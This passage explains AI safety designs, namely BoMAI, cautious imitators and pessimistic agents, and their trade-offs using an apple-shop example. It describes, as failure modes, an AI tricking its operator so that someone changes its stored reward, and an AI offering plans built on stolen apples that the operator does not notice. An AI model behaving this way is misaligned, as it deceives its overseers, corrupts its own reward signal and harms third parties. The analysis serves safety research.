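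But BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, he gets someone to change that number. To discourage such beliefs, BoMAI's prior penalises world-models for the memory they use to predict events during an episode. A model that tracks the outside world should need more of this memory than one that tracks only the room. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability approaching 1 as the penalty grows, BoMAI eventually plans only with models that give it no reason to influence the outside world.

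The proof rests on the following assumptions:

- The true world and the policy of the human mentor who explores on BoMAI's behalf are among those it considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that would give BoMAI a reason to influence the outside world needs more memory than the true model.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The argument also depends on the room keeping information in while the door is shut. The assumption about memory has only indirect support, from a public leaderboard on which the better learning programs used more memory in larger environments. The result does not cover how BoMAI behaves before its models become accurate.

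Even if all the assumptions hold, BoMAI doesn't respect property. If the operator asks how to stock a shop cheaply, BoMAI has a reason to offer whatever plan will impress him before he opens the door. That plan could involve stolen apples, as long as he doesn't notice they are stolen.

### What each agent gives up

A second shop sells the same apples at half the price, so buying one there is worth 9.5 instead of 9. The mentor, who doesn't care about the difference, flips a coin to choose a shop and averages 9.25 per visit.

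| Agent | Long-run reward per visit | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious imitator | 9.25 | any improvement on the mentor |
| Reward-seeking agent held close to the cautious imitator | about 9.3 over 1,000 visits, with a budget of 20 nats | most of the improvement |
| Pessimistic agent | at least 9.25, and probably more | new activities, until the mentor tries them |
| BoMAI | cannot shop | all direct action outside the room |

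The imitator flips the coin too, because the mentor does. An agent that spreads a budget of 20 nats over 1,000 visits can depart slightly from the coin's odds on each visit and choose the cheaper shop about 60 per cent of the time. With an ordinary imitator as its reference, the agent could instead wait for an unprecedented event and use its budget once to switch permanently to the cheaper shop, but it could switch to theft in the same way. The cautious imitator prevents both switches.

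The pessimistic agent loses the least in this example. In a similar case, where the mentor chooses between two rewards by tossing a fair coin, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent picks the better option more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. They also expect the agent to do better than a human mentor on most tasks, because people often miss patterns that the evidence makes 99 per cent certain. This argument is informal, and it is weaker at the levels of pessimism that a complicated property rule would require. At $1-\beta = 4 \times 10^{-21}$, the agent can exploit a pattern only if the pattern holds even in models that the agent considers almost impossible.

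The example also assumes that the mentor already uses both shops. If the cheaper one opened yesterday, a pessimistic agent with a high enough $\beta$ will not go there before the mentor does. The agent may take a long time to hand control to him, because it becomes less likely to do so as it grows confident that he has nothing better to offer. If the mentor never visits the cheaper shop, the agent could therefore keep paying the higher price indefinitely.
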